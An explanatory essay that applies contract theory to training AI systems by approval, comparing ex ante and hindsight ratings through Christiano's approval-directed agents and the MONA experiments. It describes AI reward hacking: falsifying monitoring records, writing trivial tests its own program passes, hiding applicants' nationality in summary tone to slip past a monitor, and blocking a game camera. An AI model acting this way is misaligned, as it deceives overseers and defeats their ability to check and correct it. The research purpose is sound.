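In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a person called Hugh who oversees an AI system called Arthur. Before it acts, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed system, which takes whatever action best achieves some outcome. In a game of chess, a goal-directed Arthur would play the moves most likely to win, while an approval-directed Arthur would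 play the moves that Hugh thinks are good.

One objection is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so its decisions can be no better than those of the less able of the two. Christiano replies that Hugh can be much better at rating actions than he would be at choosing them in real time. Arthur only has to predict the ratings, so it can make a decision in a second based on how Hugh would rate it after hours of thought. Hugh can also rate the small steps in Arthur's search through possible chess moves, get advice from earlier AI systems, and use "the benefit of hindsight".

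Christiano expects approval-directed agents to fail more safely than goal-directed ones. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. A system with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from him.

### What hindsight changes

Christiano lists hindsight alongside powerful computers and extra assistants, but hindsight, unlike the other two, changes which actions earn Arthur high ratings. If Hugh rates an action on what he expects to come of it, nothing that happens afterwards can raise the rating. But if he rates it on what he sees afterwards, Arthur does best to take whichever action will leave Hugh with the best impression. Arthur then acts like a goal-directed system whose goal is to please Hugh.

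This would do no harm if Hugh could see everything. In practice he would see test scores, reports and records, and Arthur's actions can affect all of them. Hugh's carelessness is then more dangerous, because Arthur gains by falsifying any record Hugh doesn't check.

Christiano considers a version of Arthur that learns from ratings Hugh enters later. He argues that it would not try to manipulate the ratings, because it only predicts them. But he adds that the prediction depends on what Arthur expects to do, since Arthur's current actions affect what Hugh says later. It seems, then, that this version of Arthur might still manipulate the ratings, because if it predicts that a falsified report will impress Hugh, falsifying the report has the highest predicted rating.

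Hindsight can also mislead when nobody falsifies anything. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will collapse. If Hugh gives 1 to the action that turns out best and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses.

One remedy is for Hugh to give the 1 to whichever action was best before anyone knew whether the bridge would hold. Another is to make the ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose a safe crossing is worth 1, a detour 0.9 and a collapse −100. Crossing then has an expected rating of −0.01, so Arthur takes the detour. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies. The first remedy requires Hugh to ignore what he knows about the result, and the principals in Brownback and Kuhn's experiment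 failed to do that even when they could see the agent's effort exactly.

### An example with three actions

Suppose an AI system maintains a company's software and can respond to a fault in three ways. It can make a standard repair, or it can redesign the faulty part, which works better, though the overseer doesn't understand why it would. It can also alter the monitoring records so that they show no faults. The table shows each action's true value, the value the overseer expects it to have, and the value it seems to have after she looks at the records.

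| Action | True worth | Worth the overseer foresees | Worth she sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard repair | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Redesign | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Altering the records | −10 | 0 | 9 |

If she rates actions on what she can foresee (ex ante approval), the standard repair gets the highest rating and the company gains 5. If she rates them after seeing the results (hindsight approval), altering the records does, and the company loses 10. If the system could not alter the records, hindsight approval would favour the redesign and the company would gain 8.

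The choice therefore depends on how likely the system is to find a way to alter the records. If the chance is 1 in 6, hindsight approval is worth 5 on average, the same as ex ante approval. If the chance is greater, ex ante approval is better. If altering the records would cost the company 100 instead of 10, hindsight approval would be better only if the chance were below 1 in 36.

The overseer can do better by using both ratings than by using either alone, just as an employer in Raith's model can do better by paying for both effort and results. The standard repair averages 5 across the two ratings, the redesign 5.5 and altering the records 4.5, so the redesign has the highest average. It still scores highest with any weight on hindsight between 40% and 75%.

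Averaging fails if the altered records look good enough. If they showed a worth of 15, the average would be 7.5 and the system would alter the records. A safer option is a veto, where the overseer could rule out any action she expects to be worth less than 2 and rate the others on their results. The system would then choose the redesign, no matter how good the altered records would look.

None of these schemes works if the overseer doesn't recognise the bad action beforehand. If the system could describe altering the records as routine maintenance, she might expect it to be worth 6, and the system would choose that action under ex ante approval too. Christiano foresaw that Hugh might rate an action highly because he doesn't understand it, and that a system that maximises his ratings might find and take that action. He suggests making the system's internal steps approval-directed as well.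 Hugh would not approve of a search for mistakes in his own ratings, so Arthur would not carry one out.

The overseer could also improve her foresight. If an assistant explained the redesign well enough for her to expect a worth of 7, the redesign would be chosen under ex ante approval and the company would gain 8, with no reward for altering records. But an assistant who can explain a good action clearly may also be able to persuade her to approve a bad one.

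### How the theory lines up

The example contains most of the problem that economists study when they compare input and output pay.

| In contract theory | In training by approval |
|---|---|
| Input | The action, as the overseer judges it beforehand |
| Output | The results, as the overseer sees them |
| Distortion | Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high rating in a way its designers did not want |
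| Specific knowledge | The AI's better understanding of which action is best |
| Forcing contract | Approval only for the action the overseer thinks best |

Altering the records corresponds to the model in Holmström's Nobel lecture in which the agent can raise a performance measure by manipulation as well as by useful work. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on AI systems with badly chosen objectives, also connects such systems to principal-agent models, which show how an agent that optimises a measurable stand-in for the principal's goal can move away from that goal.

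The redesign is like Prendergast's project in Armenia, where headquarters doesn't know which decisions are right. His argument favours hindsight approval more strongly as AI systems come to understand more than their overseers do, because approval in advance then rules out more good actions. But his argument needs a good measure of results, and he worried that accounts might be easiest to doctor where headquarters knows least. An AI system that understands its work much better than its overseer does is also likely to find more ways to mislead her.

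Prat's model of the investment adviser predicts a drawback of ex ante approval. When the client sees only the adviser's choice, the adviser makes the standard investment, whatever he knows. An AI system that learns from ex ante ratings will likewise learn to make the standard repair. The mechanism differs slightly, since the adviser conforms to protect his reputation, while the AI system conforms because the ratings favour conventional actions.

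*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) stresses that conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem. Even an agent with exactly the principal's interests can do what she does not want because one of them lacks information. In the software example, a system that cared only about the company would want to make the redesign, but an overseer relying on ex ante approval would rate the redesign below the standard repair.

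The analogy is weakest where it matches input pay with ex ante approval. Firms that pay for inputs mostly pay for hours or for steps on a list, which can be measured without relying on anyone's opinion. An overseer who rates an action beforehand is forecasting its results. Her rating is closer to a supervisor's judgement, except that she gives it before she knows the results. Studies of hourly wages therefore offer little evidence about how well ex ante approval would work.

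### Training is not payment

A salesman already wants money when he is hired, and a commission gives him a reason to do what earns it. Training adjusts an AI system so that highly rated actions become more likely, without giving it anything it could keep or spend. This removes several of the costs that contract theory associates with paying for results.

The AI system cannot turn down the job, so its developer faces no participation constraint and pays no wage to cover the burden of the work. It also pays no risk premium for unpredictable ratings. It gives up no rent, because it can lower ratings without limit and at no expense, whereas the principal with the risky project had to give up 10 to an agent she couldn't fine. If risk were the only objection to paying for results, AI developers should always rate actions after the results are known. The remaining objections are distortion, delay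 and the effect of luck on learning.

Noise in the results slows training. Suppose two actions are worth 5 and 8 on average, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each result. A developer who wants the measured gap to be twice its standard error needs about 90 trials of each action. If the standard deviation is 30, she needs 800. Ratings given before the results are known don't contain this luck, so the system can learn from fewer trials. But if the overseer wrongly expects the better action to be worth 3, the system will learn to prefer the worse one, and more trials won't correct the mistake.

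Rare disasters show another difference between training and payment. Mirrlees's ruinous fine motivates the worker even though it is almost never imposed, because the worker has read the contract. A system that learns only from the ratings it receives cannot learn from a penalty it has never had. If it crossed Christiano's bridge 100 times in training, there would be a 37% chance that the bridge never collapsed, in which case every rating would have encouraged it to cross. Rare checks with large fines would often fail to train a system for the same reason. An overseer who knows the bridge is weak can give crossing a low rating the first time.

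Some AI systems do seem to respond to what they believe about the rules, much as an employee responds to a contract. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from before its safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents said that the program grading the model's work rewarded one style of code, while its users or developers preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the copies then wrote code in different styles, each matching what it had read about the grader, the model was giving weight to what it thought the grader rewarded.

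The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed close to zero. In a test where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise, the later version's honesty also depended much more on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. The gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

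These findings make the payment analogy more accurate for such models. They also bear on a doubt Christiano had about his proposal. He was unsure whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed behaviour appearing inside it, and thought this was probably the most important question to settle. Arthur asks what Hugh would say even when Hugh is not looking, but a model that has learned to seek a grader's reward might behave differently once it believes no one is grading it.

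Promises in a prompt seem to have much less effect. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) ran 240 trials with two language models on 60 office-type tasks whose results could be checked, and found no detectable effect of incentive wording. Changing the resources the models received raised their success rate on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The change in resources looks more like giving a worker better tools than paying him more. With only 240 trials, the study could have missed a small effect of the wording.

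The trainer can also choose what the agent wants, which an employer can do only by hiring carefully. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) observe in *Teaming Up with AI* that monetary incentives can align a human worker with a firm's goals, while an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear and depends on its training. But they add that developers can program the agent's objective or have it learn one from data. If that worked perfectly, the AI system would be like the repairman who cares about the machine exactly as its owner does.

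Contract theory also assumes that a principal can use an informative measurement without damaging it, but training an AI model on a signal can make the signal less informative. That is one reason to hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, which OpenAI recommended in September 2026 so that models do not learn to evade the people and programs that monitor that reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

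### Formal models of reward hacking

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield brought contract theory into AI alignment in 2019. They explained reward hacking by treating an AI system's reward as an incomplete contract, one that leaves some situations uncovered. People at work usually fill such gaps with common sense and shared standards, which AI systems lack. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls the 2019 work mostly conceptual and replaces it with a problem that a computer can solve. The principal chooses the rewards first, and the language model responds with choices that are partly random.

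Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. A developer cares about many qualities of an AI system's work, but her evaluation covers only some of them. The system has limited computing effort to divide among them all. Suppose *w* is how much a quality matters to the developer, *r* is the reward the evaluation attaches to it, and λ is the degree to which the evaluation, rather than the developer's real aims, drives the system. The system then behaves as if the quality had the weight

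λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* if the evaluation covers it,

(1 − λ)*w* if it does not.

Suppose there are two equally important qualities, the evaluation covers one of them with *r* = *w*, and each quality equals the square root of the effort the system puts into it. If λ is 1/2, the system puts 80% of its effort into the covered quality, and total quality is about 5% below the best possible. If λ is 0.9, the system puts 99% of its effort there, and total quality is about 23% below the best possible.

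Wang and Huang divide the system's weight on a quality by the quality's true weight to get a distortion index. If all qualities respond to effort in the same way, an evaluated quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort. For example, if an evaluation gives higher scores to longer answers and the developer prefers short ones, the system will write too much. They argue that a developer can calculate the index before releasing a system because she can inspect the program that scores its answers, while an employer usually can't see how a performance measure responds to each activity. This is an advantage over an ordinary employment contract, but the program scores only text, so the developer still has to decide which qualities matter, how much each is worth and how to recognise them in the text.

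Wang and Huang also consider what happens when a system can use more tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. Each tool can go wrong on its own, and so can each pair of tools used together. If every pair matters, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check and 100 tools create at least 5,050. A developer who can check five qualities per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. They prove that the share of qualities checked falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs.

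They conclude from this that reward hacking gets worse without limit, which doesn't follow from falling coverage alone. With equally important qualities, λ = 1/2 and *r* = *w*, the loss in their model is about 1% with 10 tools and 3.5% with 100, but only about 0.5% with 1,000. The system in the model keeps some concern for the developer's real aims and divides it correctly among the qualities that nobody checks, so an evaluation that covers almost none of the qualities causes almost no distortion. The conclusion needs a further assumption, for instance that the reward concentrates more heavily on the few qualities the evaluation still covers.

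So far, the model treats the evaluation as fixed, so nothing in it corresponds to altering the records. Wang and Huang discuss that possibility separately. They conjecture that beyond some level of ability, a system would spend part of its effort making its work harder to evaluate, and that the developer could then be worse off with a more capable system. They say they have not proved this.

### Contracts with businesses that run AI

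Contract theory applies directly when the agent is a company that sells the work of an AI system, because the company has costs and keeps the money. Many such companies charge by the token, a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes. This is a form of input-based pay, but tokens are a poor measure of input. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) point out in *Contracting for LLM Delegation* that charging by the token rewards long-winded answers and gives the seller a reason to secretly use a cheaper model.

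They analyse a contract that pays the seller a share of the value of the result. The seller secretly chooses which model to use and how many tokens to spend, and each extra token improves the result by less than the one before. Let τ be the smallest share at which he would spend any tokens on a given model. If only that model is available, the customer does best by offering a share of √τ. When τ is 0.04, she offers 20%, the seller reaches 80% of the quality the model is capable of, and she keeps 64% of the maximum value it could produce. A larger share would improve the result but leave her with less.

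If a more capable and more expensive model is also available, the seller may switch to it once his share passes a certain threshold. The customer may therefore do best to offer more than √τ, because a small increase that takes the share past the threshold brings a sudden improvement. Sreenivas and Larson estimated the cost and quality curves of pairs of open-weight models (models anyone can download) on mathematics problems and general knowledge questions. When simple learning algorithms played the customer and the seller, they settled close to the contract and response that the theory predicts.

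The contract relies on measuring quality accurately, which is easy for mathematics problems with known answers. For a legal opinion or a business plan, the customer would again have the problem that the measure misses some of the work.

Firms also have to choose an AI system before they can supervise it. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, divide the problems firms face into characteristics that are hidden before they adopt a model and actions that are hidden afterwards. A firm can screen models with benchmark tests, as it might interview job applicants, and then monitor the answers of the model it chooses. The framework organises existing remedies but does not test whether they work.

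*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) studies a principal who understands the situation better than the agent does. She doesn't know which mistaken beliefs he has, so she offers some contracts partly to find out from his response. The researchers in Karnataka were in a similar position, since they knew more about preventing haemorrhages than the least trained providers did. The overseer in the software example is in the opposite position, because the AI system knows why the redesign works and she does not.

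### What the models take for granted

Models in which the agent knows more than the principal usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. She may not know which customers a salesman should visit, but she knows that he is choosing between customers. The overseer of an AI system may not know all the possible actions, for example if she has never thought that the system could alter the monitoring records. An economist can add this action to a model and show that rewarding good records encourages it. But the model can't show whether a real AI system will find such an action or whether the overseer will recognise it, and the choice between ex ante and hindsight approval depends mostly on those two things.

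Carroll's theorem on linear contracts seems to come closest to solving this problem. It guarantees the principal a minimum profit even when she knows only some of the actions available to the agent. The guarantee works because the output is real money, which the principal and agent share. An overseer who sees only records has no such guarantee, because an AI system can raise its rating by altering the records without producing anything for her.

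Most of the theory also assumes that someone will enforce the contract. An employer who catches a salesman inventing orders can withhold his commission or take him to court. An AI developer can likewise lower the rating and retrain the system, but only if she discovers the misconduct and the system cannot prevent her from changing it.

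## Experiments: training AI systems on foresight or on outcomes

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries things, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat what earned them. When a task takes several steps, the developer has to choose how to divide the credit among them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with its own reward and every reward that follows. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing the later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how much the step will help. They compared this method, a version of the ex ante approval that Christiano imagined for Arthur, with ordinary training on three artificial tasks.

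### How MONA assigns credit

Write *r*ₜ for the reward at step *t* of a task. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for that step is

*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + … up to the last step,

though many versions give later rewards less weight. Under MONA, the credit is

*r*ₜ + *a*ₜ,

where *a*ₜ is the overseer's approval. She gives it after considering the step but without seeing what comes of it.

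MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because later events can't change the credit for an earlier step, while the approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead. A system trained this way can still learn long plans, but only if their steps make sense to the overseer.

In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes a program to pass them. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. The next table uses invented scores to compare thorough tests with trivial ones that almost any program would pass.

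| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Reward for the program | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA favours thorough tests, though by just 0.01. The overseer only has to rate the trivial tests slightly lower, and doesn't have to recognise them as a trick.

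Farquhar and colleagues call a reward hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps working together. MONA removes the incentive to learn such hacks. It doesn't address single-step hacks, such as persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. A system trained with MONA could also still hack for another reason, such as a goal it acquired elsewhere in training.

### Tests that any program can pass

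For the programming task, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, short problems described in words, using 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. The model wrote ten tests for each problem, and an untrained copy scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The model being trained then wrote a program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The task imitates work in which a developer can't check the result herself and relies on the system to define success.

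After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was writing the same easy test ten times. When a problem asked for a program to sort a list, the model tested its program only on a list that was already in order, and the program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, its programs typically returned a constant.

Ordinary training produced a higher measured reward than MONA but worse programs, which did badly on tests the researchers had held back. The researchers ran each method ten times with the same grader, so the difference came from how each method assigned credit.

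Gemini already solved such problems well, so the researchers made room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. They believe this subtly affected its learning. The experiment therefore doesn't show how soon a model would learn the hack if it were trying to do well from the start.

The result also depends on the grader. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the grader probably favoured fuller tests a little, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. If it had scored all correct tests equally, MONA would have given the model no reason to choose thorough tests over trivial ones, and the result would have depended on which kind the model tended to write at the start. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are the shortest. The researchers did not test a neutral grader. Lindner argues that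 a slightly biased one is more like a human overseer, who would also find ten identical tests odd.

The model also sometimes found a single-step hack, writing programs that listed the test inputs one by one and returned the expected answer to each. The researchers discouraged this by deducting reward for long programs.

### Nationality hidden in a loan summary

In another task, the same model reviewed invented loan applications. It first wrote a summary that was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application after reading only the summary. A second model, the monitor, deducted reward if the summary mentioned or hinted at nationality.

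A decision that matched the data earned 1, and any other decision lost 1. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's income and expenses predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time. A model that ignored nationality could therefore earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

The model received a reward of more than 0.4 under ordinary training and about 0.4 under MONA. The monitor almost never objected in either case. Under ordinary training, the model had hidden nationality in the tone of its summaries. For example, it described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but when the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that the same figures needed careful consideration. When the researchers then changed nationality throughout the data, rewards fell sharply for the model under ordinary training and barely changed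 for the one under MONA.

The researchers gave the summaries to an untrained copy of the model to test whether the hack involved both steps. Early in training, the slanted tone swayed the copy too, so most of the hack was in the summary. Later, the trained model read its own hints better than the copy did.

In one run, the researchers reversed the monitor's score by mistake, so the model earned extra reward for mentioning nationality. It still hid nationality in the tone. They think this happened because the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. If so, a developer who hides a model's reasoning from graders, as OpenAI recommended, can't be sure the reasoning will stay readable.

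A real lender's data would rarely reward discrimination as strongly as these data did. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn the same code if the advantage were smaller.

### Blocking the camera

The last task, Camera Dropbox, is a small game that doesn't use a language model. An agent on a four-by-four grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. The designers want it to push in only one box. The game ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in.

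The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training and to push in one box under MONA. It hacked more often when the researchers let the training look more steps ahead. When they added random errors to the approval, the training had to look further ahead before the agent did the job well. Even with large errors, they found a setting that gave good performance without hacking. In a further experiment, they started with an agent that always hacked, and training it with MONA stopped the hacking.

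The researchers calculated the approval by working out how well a player who pushes in exactly one box would do from each position. The overseer therefore already knew the right behaviour, like a principal who can write a forcing contract. Random errors are also easier to cope with than the systematic mistakes a person might make.

### What MONA gives up

In the two language-model tasks, the extra reward that MONA gave up came from useless tests and discrimination. In other tasks, it could come from good ideas. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a mistake and later called brilliant. An overseer would have rated the move poorly in advance, as she would the software redesign in the previous section.

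How much MONA loses depends on the overseer. MONA provably earns at least as much as an expert if approval equals the future reward the expert could expect after each step, and it earns the maximum if approval equals the future reward of the best possible player. But these proofs count the reward that the system actually receives. In the camera game, the best possible player blocks the camera, so approval based on a perfect forecast of the reward would teach the hack.

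In 2025, the researchers presented MONA as a method for AI systems much more capable than those of the time. They did not recommend it for existing systems, which they thought were too weak to pose serious risks, and advised developers to monitor those more closely first.

### When the overseer consults a good forecaster

MONA prevents multi-step hacks only if approval reflects the overseer's understanding rather than the actual outcome. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues stopped rating each summary and instead gave it to a fixed copy of the model, which made a decision. The score of that decision became the reward for the summary. The model being trained could no longer develop a code with its later self, because it was not rewarded for its own later decision. But it learned to slant its summaries so that nationality affected the fixed copy's decisions.

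An accurate forecaster can reintroduce the hack in the same way. Suppose an overseer who can't judge the summaries uses a prediction market, in which traders bet on how each decision will score. The price for a neutral summary is 0.4. Some traders notice the code in a slanted summary and bid its price up to 0.9. The overseer approves the slanted summary without knowing why its price is higher. She has a principal-agent problem with the traders, who earn money from accurate forecasts, not from telling her about the hack.

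Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of forming approval, starting with the safest:

| How the overseer forms her approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself | She rejects good plans that she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the step will be to the system | She rejects good steps that she doesn't understand |
| She asks a better forecaster | The forecaster may foresee a hack and not mention it |
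| She finishes the task herself, perhaps in a simulation, and looks at the score | The system can nudge her into completing a hack |
| The system finishes the task in a simulation | Any hack that works in the simulation earns approval |
| The system finishes the task in the real world | This is the same as ordinary training |

They expect the method in the second row to be right in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than making one and carrying it out. They tested only parts of the list and left the rest for later work.

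### A reproduction with imperfect overseers

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), Heath set out to explore this ranking in the camera game. He or she confirmed the original comparison from data the MONA researchers had released, without repeating their full training runs. Heath then trained new agents with approval of varying quality. Some of it was exact, some contained random or systematic errors, and some came from simple statistical models trained on examples of play. One of these models estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the difference between the two estimates was the approval.

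| Result | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hacked | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

With learned approval, the agent never hacked but usually failed at the task. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The best run with learned approval had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most of the settings only once. With more training, the agent might have learned either the task or the hack.

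Learned approval of this kind also needs examples labelled as hacks, whereas MONA should work even if nobody can recognise a hack. Heath varied the quality of the approval but not how much it depended on achieved results. The lowest-ranked methods, which rely on playing the task out, remain untested in this game.

### When foresight misleads

An overseer can mispredict where an AI system's actions will lead. Filan gave Lindner an example from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI system is writing a book and the overseer judges the first paragraph by how she expects the book to turn out. If she expects it to sell well and doesn't realise that it will be propaganda for AI, she approves the paragraph. Her approval then rewards the first step of a harmful plan, even though she has seen none of its results.

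Showing evaluators more of the consequences can correct some mistakes of this kind. *RLHS* (2025), by Liang and colleagues, studied AI systems that advise people. For example, a shopper might give a high rating to an AI adviser that says a product has the feature he wants, then discover later that the feature is missing. The method in *RLHS* simulates what happens after the advice and shows this to evaluators before they rate it. In three simulated advisory tasks and in experiments with people, it produced significantly more useful advice than immediate ratings did, and users remained satisfied. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may miss the consequences of longer, many-stage tasks. Farquhar and colleagues reply that this use of hindsight addresses flattery, which is a single-step hack, and that for very capable systems it would be safer to improve the ratings given in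 advance. The two sets of results are compatible, since simulated consequences help if they reveal what the adviser left out, but in the loan task the model learned to influence the simulation itself.

### Grading steps and grading answers

Researchers who train language models to solve maths problems can grade the final answer, which is an output, or each step of the working, which is closer to an input. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that the two methods led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but that getting correct reasoning as well required grading the steps or using an automatic grader that imitated such grading. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and found that a grader trained on individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions than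 one trained on final answers. Both studies used problems with known answers, so they don't show what happens when nobody can check the result.

The MONA experiments showed in 2025 that grading each step is not enough to prevent multi-step hacks. Ordinary training in those experiments also graded each step, but it added later rewards to the credit for earlier steps. The source of the grade matters too. Some automatic methods grade a step by finishing the problem several times from that point and counting the correct answers. These methods measure an output even though they grade individual steps, and Farquhar and colleagues exclude them from MONA. They probably do little harm in maths, where a model can't change the right answer.

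*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) shows that grading agents only on results can teach them a shortcut. In the basic game, two language-model agents each choose from a list of options, one of which is unsafe. An agent cannot discover its own unsafe option, but it can pay a fee to look up the other's and post a warning. Malenfant used a program that repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions to raise its score in the game. With the model Muse Spark 1.1, the share of games in which both agents chose correctly rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the use of look-ups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

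The unsafe option was always the one that appeared most valuable, and the new instructions relied on this pattern, so the agents no longer needed to look anything up. When Malenfant made the unsafe option unrelated to apparent value, success fell to 12.5%. When the unsafe option was the least valuable one, success fell to zero.

Malenfant then scored each look-up by how much it improved the result, compared with a matched game in which the agent didn't look. Instructions written with this score kept the agents looking things up, and they worked under all three patterns. However, some smaller models still didn't use the warnings well. The method also requires the designer to already know that looking things up is the right action.

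### Language models in contract games

Malenfant also tested whether models respond to a share of the output as contract theory predicts. In this version, a script decided the partner's moves. An agent that looked up its partner's unsafe option gave up a certain 0.35 and paid a fee *k*. In return, the team succeeded, and the agent received a share α of a prize worth 1. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should therefore look when

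α > 0.35 + *k*.

With a fee of 0.10, for example, it should look if its share is above 0.45, but for the pair together, looking was worthwhile at any share.

Each model made 3,015 decisions at nine different fees. The share at which GPT-5.6 Sol began to look differed from the predicted share by 0.013 on average, compared with 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 looked more than half the time at every share, so they had no threshold to compare with the prediction.

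Fable 5 looked in 97.9% of the cases where looking lowered its own payoff, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its explanations, it sometimes acknowledged the loss and prioritized keeping the partner from an unsafe choice. In the full game, where another model played the partner, Fable 5 looked only 55.6% of the time when looking was free and 5.6% at a fee of 0.15. A firm therefore couldn't predict from one setting how the model would behave in another.

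The agents in Malenfant's game could read the exact payoffs, and their task was mostly to choose between them. The game doesn't show whether they would respond as closely to an incentive that was only attached to other work. Su argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it, and proposes measuring that response instead of assuming it.

Other experiments concern hold-up, a problem that arises when one party to a deal has to invest first. Once she has spent the money, the other party can demand better terms, and if she expects this, she may not invest at all. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that option contracts did not solve the problem for pairs of leading models that could renegotiate. The researchers told each agent to maximise its own principal's profit. Each game took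 place only once, so neither agent had a reputation to protect, unlike the firms in Baker and colleagues' model.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) studies models that negotiate contracts in ordinary language and then carry them out over time. It reports that the models got less out of their contracts than a simple rule for making concessions did. They left out provisions for changing circumstances, which ordinary language allows, and broke contracts when it was convenient. Direct prohibitions and incentives based on repeated dealings reduced the breaches, but often made the contracts substantially less valuable. The paper concludes that AI agents will need real institutional incentives to keep contracts reliably. An agent that plays for points has no money or business to lose, so the games don't show how well such incentives would work.
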